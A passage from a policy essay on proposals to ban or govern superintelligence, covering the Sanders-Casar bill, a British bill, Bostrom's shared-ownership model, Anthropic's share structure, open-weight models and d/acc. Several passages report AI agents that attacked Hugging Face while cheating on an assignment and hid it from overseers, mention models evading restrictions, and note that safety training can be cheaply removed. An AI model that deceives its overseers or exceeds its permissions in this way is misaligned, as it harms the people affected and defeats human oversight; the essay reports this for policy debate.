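The bill therefore also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six of these, and that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), others include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or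 biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The ban covers a company's internal use as well as public releases, which would be an important change because OpenAI was using the model behind the Hugging Face attack internally.

A cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would apply these rules, with advice from a board of scientists. Developers would submit plans before starting work on an advanced model and would need the department's approval to deploy it. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a company to take a dangerous system off the internet, modify it or disable it. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that somebody built anyway, though this might not be possible if the system had escaped its builders' control.

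Individuals who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies could lose their authorization to operate and forfeit intellectual property and other assets. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department toward international agreements to ban superintelligence and would make it American policy to use export controls for the same purpose.

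Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path was an "existential catastrophe for humanity", according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach".

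The bill is still in committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. After the November elections, Sanders urged "the new Democratic majority" to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, Common Dreams reports. President Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence." If he vetoed the bill, it would need two-thirds of the votes in each house to become law, including those of many Republicans. Bannon's signature on the 2025 statement shows that some people on the right oppose superintelligence, but a politician risks much less by signing a statement than by voting to override a president.

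### The British bill

On September 8, 2026, Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the British Parliament that would ban superintelligence in the UK and require the government to lead efforts toward a worldwide ban. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti calls it the world's first bill to prohibit superintelligence and reports that it has cross-party support. Miotti runs ControlAI, the campaign group behind the bill, so he is not a neutral source. More than 70 parliamentarians have asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to adopt the bill. Bills from individual members rarely become law without government support.

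Britain has more influence over this industry than most countries because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But a British ban alone might do little more than move the work, since Google could transfer its researchers and computing to California. The duty to seek an international agreement is therefore the more important half of the bill. That duty would also be hard to enforce, because a government can "lead" on an agreement by making speeches. A law could require the government to publish a draft treaty by a certain date and report to Parliament on which countries had refused to sign and why.

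### Would the ban cover today's AI?

Reason argues that the American bill would outlaw AI that people already use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' press release, in which they wrote that today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI." Both abilities are on the list of precursors. A developer might dispute that its AI "greatly" accelerates research, even at the pace METR measured at Anthropic. But the bill also covers any system that can "automate" research, without the qualifier "greatly."

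Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and Tom's Guide notes it would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. Both statements could be true even if the bill made the best current models illegal. The item about deceiving humans is especially broad, because almost any chatbot can tell a convincing lie if a user asks it to play a character. Read literally, the ban on possession could also apply to someone who had downloaded an open-weight model with one of the listed abilities.

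The sponsors have good reason to include precursors. If nobody can control superintelligence, a law that applies only once it exists would come too late. Casar also said the bill would "immediately halt other dangerous AI capabilities", so he means to cover some abilities that exist now. But a person who faces 20 years in prison for recklessness needs to know what the law prohibits, and this list gives too little guidance. For weapons, Congress could set a measurable limit, such as a cap on how much a model raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous step compared with ordinary internet searches. Deception would be harder to measure. The law might cover only models that deceive their own developers or operators to avoid oversight.

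Sam Raus makes a broader version of the complaint in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026). He writes that superintelligence has no technical, scientific or legal definition, and that the government should enforce existing laws against fraud, hacking and theft when people use AI to break them. Those laws work reasonably well when a person commits the crime and others can repair the damage, but they deter much less when the software acts without anybody's instruction. The Hugging Face attack involved more than 1,000 agents, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what they had done, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders).

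### A narrower ban on self-improvement

In November Casar proposed a smaller first step. On the podcast *Machine Gods* he said a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (RSI) would be an important priority for the next Congress and might win some Republican support. He had posted "Ban RSI" online the day after METR published its findings about Anthropic.

A narrow bill would avoid most of the disputes about deception and weapons and could take effect without first creating a new department. It would also address recursive self-improvement, the process that could turn a small lead into an enormous one. But when the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the larger bill. Reason found that the term "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in that bill and is not defined.

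Congress would have to choose how much automation to ban. A ban on any AI that substantially speeds up AI research would forbid what the leading companies do every day, since Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. If Congress banned only research with no human involvement, a company could comply by having one employee approve each step without understanding it. Amodei's proposed waiting period avoids this problem, because an inspector can check a date more easily than whether somebody was really in charge. But it would only slow the process, so it wouldn't satisfy people who think superintelligence is uncontrollable. It might work better to combine a waiting period for every significantly stronger model with a ban on using the model for research until people outside the company could explain how it had been trained and what it was doing.

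### Would a national ban hand the lead to China?

Raus argues that a domestic ban would "tie America's hands" while Chinese companies such as DeepSeek kept going. He writes that AI will become more capable whether or not Washington is ready, so the only question is whether America leads. This is a modest claim of inevitability, because "more capable" AI need not be superintelligence. Most supporters of a ban would accept it and say that they want to stop only superintelligence.

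The objection is much stronger against the pause than against the ban on superintelligence. Being first to make something that nobody can control brings no advantage, as with mirror bacteria. But AI that finds software flaws or speeds up research is already useful to armies and businesses. A country that gave up such systems while others kept them would lose useful tools, including some that defend its own networks.

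Miotti replies that an American ban has to come with a policy of preventing superintelligence everywhere. He would start with agreements between pairs of countries, backed by deterrence and by the West's control over the supply of advanced chips. He wants a coalition of strong countries, not a global regulator. The Sanders-Casar bill fits that plan only partly, because its domestic pause would begin whether or not any other country agreed to act. Roll Call reports that people in the tech industry object to the U.S. pausing without such an agreement.

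How risky the pause would be depends on the size of the American lead. Trump said in September that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". If he is right, it could pause for some months while it negotiated and still be ahead, and its offer would be more credible because it had already stopped. If the lead is only about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate, an indefinite pause would be very risky. Congress could reduce the risk by making the pause expire after, say, four months unless China had accepted inspections or Congress voted to extend it. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies the Chinese Communist Party, has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", which would be a realistic first test.

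### Is the danger real?

The essay in Persuasion that answered Miotti's case for a treaty rejects the reasons for a ban altogether. It disputes the assumptions that intelligence can be measured and compared, that machines could improve themselves without limit, and that they would develop their own goals.

On the first, the essay argues that intelligence is a matter of judgment, more like beauty than like a quantity, and that a machine that passes the bar exam is not necessarily fit to practice law. This is a good criticism of any law that depends on comparing machines with people "across most domains", but it gives little reason to think the danger is smaller. A system that can break into a power grid is dangerous however intelligent it is, and a law can specify that ability.

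On the second, the essay describes AI that writes programs as the latest step in a long history. Early programmers gave the machine one instruction at a time, later languages turned a single command into thousands of operations, and now people can program in plain English. Each time, a person still decided what the program was for. Recursive self-improvement would remove much of that role, so the history is a weak guide to it. Almost every process levels off, as the essay says, but AI research could do so far above human ability, and the doubling that METR measured suggests it hasn't yet.

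The third assumption is the weakest part of Miotti's case if it means that machines will spontaneously come to hate people. The summer's events suggest that machines can do harm without hating anyone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had an ordinary goal, finding answers to an assignment, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that they hid their cheating while acknowledging to one another that they were breaking the rules. The essay also says that users can now read a chatbot's reasoning and so understand it better than older software. Investigators did learn a lot from the agents' messages, but only after the attack.

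The essay's argument from benefits deserves more weight. AI that could design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against it, and banning the first ability might prevent the second. Miotti says a prohibition on superintelligence would not affect other AI. The American bill is more likely to restrict useful AI, since making vaccines and making weapons require some of the same knowledge, and a model that helped with either could easily count as a precursor. The department would need to license such models for trusted laboratories instead of banning them.

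Some critics on the left fear the people who control AI rather than superintelligence. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, for example, wrote that superintelligence is not coming and that the risk is "the technofascists". The two fears call for partly different laws. Someone who worries mainly about surveillance and political manipulation would gain little from a ban on superintelligence, and might be alarmed by the new department.

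### Who would run the department?

Sanders says that "the American people and people throughout the world" must determine the future of AI, not "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". Under the bill, Congress would decide whether anyone may build superintelligence, but the department would decide how fast other advanced AI develops, which companies may build it and which systems have to stop. People outside the United States would have a say only if their governments negotiated one. The bill would do little to change who receives the profits from AI.

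Blaze Media's *Bern notice* takes the dangers of AI seriously but objects to giving Washington this much power. It cites the losses of the Postal Service and Amtrak but concedes that they do not show an AI regulator would fail. Its other worry, that officials would use the department for political ends, is much better founded. The president would choose the department's head, with the Senate's consent. An administration that wanted to race could approve weak rules and end the pause early. One that disliked a particular company could delay its models, which is easy to imagine given Anthropic's treatment in 2026.

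But the executive already has some of this power, as its June order against Anthropic's models showed, and a statute could at least set a standard for using it. Congress could also give the job to a commission whose members serve fixed terms and come from both parties, so that no president could replace them all at once. A commission would be slower, which matters when a company may be running a dangerous model, but a court could grant emergency orders in the meantime.

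### Promises without a law

Trump has chosen a voluntary approach, starting with the June executive order on reviewing models before release. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that he has since announced an "AI Force" and an AI czar to lead federal policy, and that ten House members from both parties have urged their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills.

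The administration has promoted the same approach abroad. On September 1 and 2, shortly before Sanders and Casar announced their bill, all G20 members endorsed principles that advise governments against creating regulators specifically for AI. According to Forkast, the principles favor applying each industry's existing rules. That suits a medical chatbot, which a health regulator can judge, but no industry's regulator is responsible for a general model that its developer uses only internally.

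The companies have also made their own promises. Sanders's office points out that Meta said in 2025 that it would "stop development" of technology it could not operate safely, that OpenAI said it would "halt further development" in similar circumstances, and that Anthropic made a comparable commitment in 2023. His office says none of them has taken meaningful steps to back up these commitments. That was a little harsh even when the office said it in September, and Anthropic has since delayed training a model. But each company set its own condition for stopping and decides whether that condition has been met.

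| Arrangement | What it restrains | Who judges compliance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' promises to stop | Development that outruns a company's safeguards | The company | None |
| June 2026 executive order | Release of some models before the government has seen them | The government tests, if the company takes part | None in the order |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, its precursors and unapproved advanced AI | A new federal department, then courts | Up to 20 years in prison, forfeiture, loss of authorization |

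Companies and officials can start voluntary arrangements in weeks and revise them as testing improves, whereas Congress may take years to pass a law and longer to correct it. Voluntary arrangements also let the government learn what these models can do before it writes binding rules. But they depend on a company's agreement when it has most reason to refuse, such as when a test shows that its most profitable model is unsafe. Casar said that relying on a company's own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry."

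A company could make its promise to stop more credible without waiting for Congress. It could publish the test results that would trigger a halt, name an outside evaluator to decide whether a model had reached them, and sign a contract that let the evaluator sue if the company carried on. Its rivals would then have less reason to fear that it was bluffing, and legislators would have a working example to copy if they later wrote a law.

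## Proposals to spread ownership and access

Some people who believe that nobody will stop AGI still reject the conclusion that a few people should run it. Some of them would let anyone in the world buy shares in the companies that build it. Others would publish the models, strengthen people's defenses against misuse, or keep human work valuable.

### Shares for everyone

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world. The host country, probably the United States, would set safety rules and could block a product or halt development of more advanced models. In return, it would promise not to nationalize the company, tax it punitively or force foreign owners to sell.

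In Bostrom's main example, a single company lists on a stock exchange. Anyone can buy ordinary shares with one vote each. Shares with ten votes might go only to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI, and founders might hold shares with a thousand votes. Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, could each own up to perhaps 20%. Bostrom also describes a version with several competing companies and does not choose between the two. He calls the model close to the status quo and says he does not hold it with very high conviction.

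The main attraction of spreading ownership of an American AI project through shares is that courts, investors and officials already know how property rights work, while a new institution would be untested. Politicians and rich people who owned shares would also have a personal reason to oppose a government seizure. A rival state that owned shares could profit from the project, which might slightly reduce its incentive to race against the project or sabotage it.

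Bostrom argues that the model is fairer than a national project like the one Aschenbrenner predicts, because Americans are only 4.2% of humanity. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and no one else had any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom guesses that the coefficient for the world's shareholdings is 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal.

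The difference is small. The same formula would give the world a score of 0.91 if 9% of people shared everything equally and the rest had nothing. A poor American would also have a stake in the national project and probably none in the company. Bostrom replies that taxes on the company's profits would pay for services in many countries, and that no country is likely to treat its project as equally owned by its citizens anyway.

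An international laboratory modeled on CERN, the physics center near Geneva, would be fairer among countries, as Bostrom accepts, and great powers might find it easier to join. But he expects it to be slow to set up and expensive for taxpayers. It would also struggle to keep secrets because its staff would come from all over the world. CERN hardly has this problem because its physicists publish their results. An international laboratory would not end the race unless governments also banned competing projects. Intelsat, the satellite consortium in which member countries voted roughly in proportion to their investment, did not stop the Soviet Union from helping to build a rival network.

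A company's advantage in speed is a drawback for anyone who wants more time for safety. Wide ownership could also make slowing down harder. Bostrom wants influential shareholders to defend the company against seizure, but those same shareholders would lose money from a moratorium. If millions of voters held shares through their pensions, a legislature would find it harder to pass one.

### The poor and the host government

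The richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth, so they could buy far more of the shares than other people could. Bostrom suggests that governments, charities and religious organizations could buy shares for people who can't afford them. But poor countries have little to spend. For example, a country with 80 million people, 1% of humanity, and an average income of $1,000 a year would have to spend $15 billion to buy 1% of a company worth $1.5 trillion. That is nearly a fifth of what the country produces in a year.

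Bostrom warns that a company with enormous profits, few employees and great military importance would tempt any government to seize it. He suggests placing data centers in several countries, so that the company's host country could not take them all. He also describes a technical safeguard in which several countries hold cryptographic keys, and the data centers run only while enough of them keep sending signed messages. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, the company would shut down once any six countries refused to sign.

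The United States would probably not give foreigners the power to shut down its most important technology. A government can also deprive foreigners of a company's benefits without seizing the company. When the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, a foreign shareholder would have kept a claim on the profits but lost the use of the models. Bostrom accepts that the host country might restrict sales, and that rivals such as China might therefore continue their own projects even if they owned shares.

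### What Anthropic sold

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The company sold about 980 million of them at $83 each, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting shares it may still have to issue. Anyone with access to a broker that trades on Nasdaq can now buy shares, but only one of the company's five classes of stock is for sale, as Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

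| Class | Holder | Claim on profits? | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, employees | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters |
| N | Partners such as Google and Amazon, and a public benefit fund | Yes | None on general matters |
| F | The seven founders, through a company called Founder LLC | No | 50.1% on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
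| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain special matters only |

The seven founders' 50.1% of the vote comes from a single share, which they vote by majority decision. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that these votes do not depend on how much of the company the founders own and that issuing new shares will not dilute them. The founders own about 10% of the company, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Each founder's ordinary shares carry another 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together, the founders therefore have about 61% of the vote.

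If one pension fund had bought every share in the public offering, it would own about 7.4% of Anthropic and have about 6.5% of the general vote. The founders could defeat a change it proposed by 61% to 39%, even if every other shareholder supported it. The fund would have no vote on the four directors chosen by the trust. It would receive $3.7 billion if the company paid out $50 billion in dividends, but it might wait a long time for that money, because Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) notes that the company expects to pay no dividend in the foreseeable future. Until then, the fund could profit only by selling its shares for more than it paid.

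The members of Anthropic's trust have no financial interest in the company, and their job is to help it serve humanity as well as its shareholders. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly, but could replace its four directors, who form a majority of the board, with people who would. But Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to reverse their board's decision in 2023. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's employees would have a legal route to a similar result if the founders agreed with them.

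Anthropic says in the filing that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. OpenAI's founders once held a similar view of themselves, but then could not agree on any one of them to trust with control. Anthropic's rule is safer than one-person control because at least four of the seven founders must agree. It also lets the company delay training a model without the risk that shareholders will vote to reverse the decision. But the founders could just as easily decide to speed up, and public shareholders would not have the voting power to stop them.

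The arrangement will change when most founders have left and their special share expires. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, so that a hostile buyer could not replace the whole board at once. The trust would hold the most power in the company, though Mowshowitz thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. He also expects superintelligence to arrive, by Anthropic's own forecasts, well before the share expires.

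Anthropic's listing fits Bostrom's model surprisingly well. He would like both profits and votes to be widely spread, but his example gives founders a thousand votes per share. Under his model, people around the world can therefore invest in AGI while seven people keep control of general shareholder votes. A government that wanted to spread control more widely could make broad voting rights a condition of the legal protections Bostrom would give the company.

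Anthropic has promised 5% of its shares to a new fund for the public, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The board may add another 2% for each 50% rise in the company's value above an undisclosed baseline. The money could go to charities, workers hurt by AI or directly to groups of people. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the first 5% is worth $75 billion, or about $9 for every person alive.

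Elon Musk recommended giving the shares directly to the public instead. The fund's shares carry no general voting rights, but shares of that class usually become ordinary voting shares when the holder transfers them to an unrelated owner. Musk's proposal would therefore spread some votes as well as money, though not enough to outvote the founders. But many recipients would probably sell at once, while a fund could hold the shares until people needed the income more.

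### Publishing the models

A developer that publishes an open-weight model gives the public powers that shareholders do not get. Users can run the model without asking permission or sending private data to the company, and can train it further for their own language or business. Researchers can examine its internals for the kind of hidden loyalties Forethought warns about, which is much harder through a chat interface. And unlike Fable 5, which the June directive took from Anthropic's customers, an open-weight model cannot be taken from its users by order.

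Publishing a model does not give people the means to build the next one. That takes a huge number of chips, along with data and engineering knowledge that developers seldom publish in full. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the best American models. Their users depend on those companies to keep publishing. OpenAI's founders planned from early on to become less open as AI advanced, and a Chinese developer that took the lead might make the same decision.

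The drawback of publishing a model is that the developer cannot recall it. A developer can fix a fault in a model on its own servers, or cut off a customer who is planning an attack, but it can do neither with a downloaded copy. Users can also remove the safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat with one graphics chip and less than $200.

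This weakens any later attempt at restraint, which is why Barnett lists the release of a dangerous model among the steps that governments could hardly undo. If a published model turned out to be capable of helping design a pandemic virus, a treaty signed the following year would not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) wrote that openness about safety methods seemed good, but that openness about source code and research could narrow the gap between competitors, leaving the leader less time for precautions. Someone who fears a single company's dominance may see that narrower gap as the benefit. Rushed development and dominance by one company call for different policies, so people who agree that AI is dangerous can disagree sharply about publishing it.

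The delay between the best closed models and the best open ones could give defenders time to prepare. Anthropic withheld Mythos in April 2026 because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. If open models trail by, for example, nine months, anyone might have similar abilities by January 2027, and defenders have until then to repair their systems. A developer could also create a delay deliberately by letting defenders use a model first and publishing it only once outside testers found that the defenders were ready. For some abilities, such as designing new diseases, nine months would not be nearly enough, and the safe choice would be not to publish the model.

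### Making defense easier

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, proposed a general version of this idea in his November 2023 essay My Techno-Optimism. He calls it d/acc, where the d can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential acceleration. Unlike effective accelerationists, he wants people to speed up mainly the technologies that help them protect themselves, such as secure software, clean indoor air, fast vaccines and tools for checking claims.

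Buterin is concerned about power as much as safety. Where attack is easy, people need a strong authority to protect them, and that authority may turn on them. They can live safely without one where defense is easy, as the Swiss did for centuries behind their mountains. He hopes that better defenses would remove the need for the thorough surveillance that Bostrom considered in 2019.

Clean air is one example of how this could work. In an invented case, if each person with a new virus infects three others, the outbreak grows. If filters and germ-killing lamps halve the infections, and better masks prevent 40% of those that remain, each person infects 3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 others, and the outbreak dies out. Several imperfect defenses can therefore be enough when combined, even if nobody knows who made the virus or monitors every laboratory.

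Critics answer that many technologies help attackers as well as defenders. An AI that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first, and an attacker needs only one important flaw that defenders haven't repaired. Defenders do have some advantages. A company can search its own code before releasing it, and Anthropic has fixed thousands of problems in its systems this way. But hospitals and small towns often take months to install available repairs.

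Defense is also hard to fund. Clean air in a station protects everyone who passes through, so the station's owner can't charge them all for it. Private investors will therefore spend too little on defense, and governments or donors have to make up the difference. Buterin favors new ways of funding such public goods, but these provide very little money compared with what companies spend on AI.

The most serious objection is that none of these measures would stop a superintelligence that its builders could not control. Filters and secure software block known methods of attack, but a far more capable opponent might find others. Buterin partly conceded the point in a follow-up essay in January 2025, saying that defenses might not be ready if AI advances very quickly. He suggested starting with legal liability and, if that was not enough, giving governments the ability to cut the world's available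 computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.

His mechanism resembles Bostrom's keys. AI chips would need signatures from several international bodies every week to keep running, and each signature would work for all the chips or none, so the signers could not favor one company. This would spread the power to stop AI without giving anyone control over who builds it. But it would still let a few international bodies halt most of the world's AI, even though he set out to make central authority unnecessary.

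### The intelligence curse

In April 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine published The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays about what happens if AI is safe, profitable and able to do nearly all paid work. The title adapts the "resource curse" of oil states, which Drago also cited against Mechanize. Drago and Laine expect AI to give companies and governments everywhere a similar reason to neglect people.

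Companies would first stop hiring beginners, because junior work is the easiest for AI to do. They would then cut the middle ranks and finally the top, a process Drago and Laine call pyramid replacement. Governments would come to rely on taxes from a few AI companies instead of from workers, and educating people would no longer add much to the economy. Strikes would lose their force, as Forethought also warns. At present a rich company has to persuade talented people to join it, and they can leave to start a rival. Once companies can buy that talent directly in the form of AI, ambitious outsiders would lose out and those who already have money would keep their lead.

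This could happen without anyone breaking the law, unlike the coups that Forethought describes. But incentives do not fully determine how governments treat people. Norway treats its citizens well despite its oil wealth. Retired people in most democracies do little paid work, but governments pay their pensions because retirees vote. Drago and Laine could answer that retired people have working relatives and once worked themselves, and that votes matter only while governments need human soldiers and officials to carry out the result. Their argument is therefore most worrying where AI replaces the state's own staff as well as other workers.

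"The Intelligence Curse" proposes three remedies: avert, diffuse and democratize. The first is to build defenses against AI disasters, much as Buterin suggests, so that fear of catastrophe does not become a reason to centralize control. The second is to spread the kind of personal AI that Drago's company builds. The third is to strengthen democratic institutions before people lose their economic power.

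Unlike these remedies, spreading ownership of AI companies would provide an income to people whose work no longer has a buyer. If everyone alive owned an equal share of these companies, the companies would have to distribute $8 trillion a year to pay each person $1,000. If the public owned only 5%, they would need $160 trillion in annual profits, more than the whole world now produces in a year. Bostrom points out that if AI made the world vastly richer, even a tiny share could meet anyone's needs. That may be right, but people would need the income when they lost their jobs, which could be years before AI created that wealth.

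Income from shares would also give people much less bargaining power than work does. OpenAI's employees got their chief executive back in 2023 because the company could not run without them. An unhappy shareholder can only sell, and the company carries on. Voting rights would help, but Anthropic's ordinary shareholders do not have enough votes to win. Even the right to dividends depends on courts and a government to enforce it, so ownership can't fully replace the political power that Drago and Laine fear people will lose.

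Open-weight models would let small firms and individuals earn money with AI that no large company can switch off. This works only while customers will pay for what a person adds, because if a model can do the whole job, customers can run it themselves.

Norway had been a democracy for decades when drillers found its first major oil field in 1969, so voters could decide who would own the oil. Governments could likewise secure a public stake in AI while employers still need workers and strikes still cost them money, either by buying voting shares for their citizens or by writing a public claim on the profits into law.
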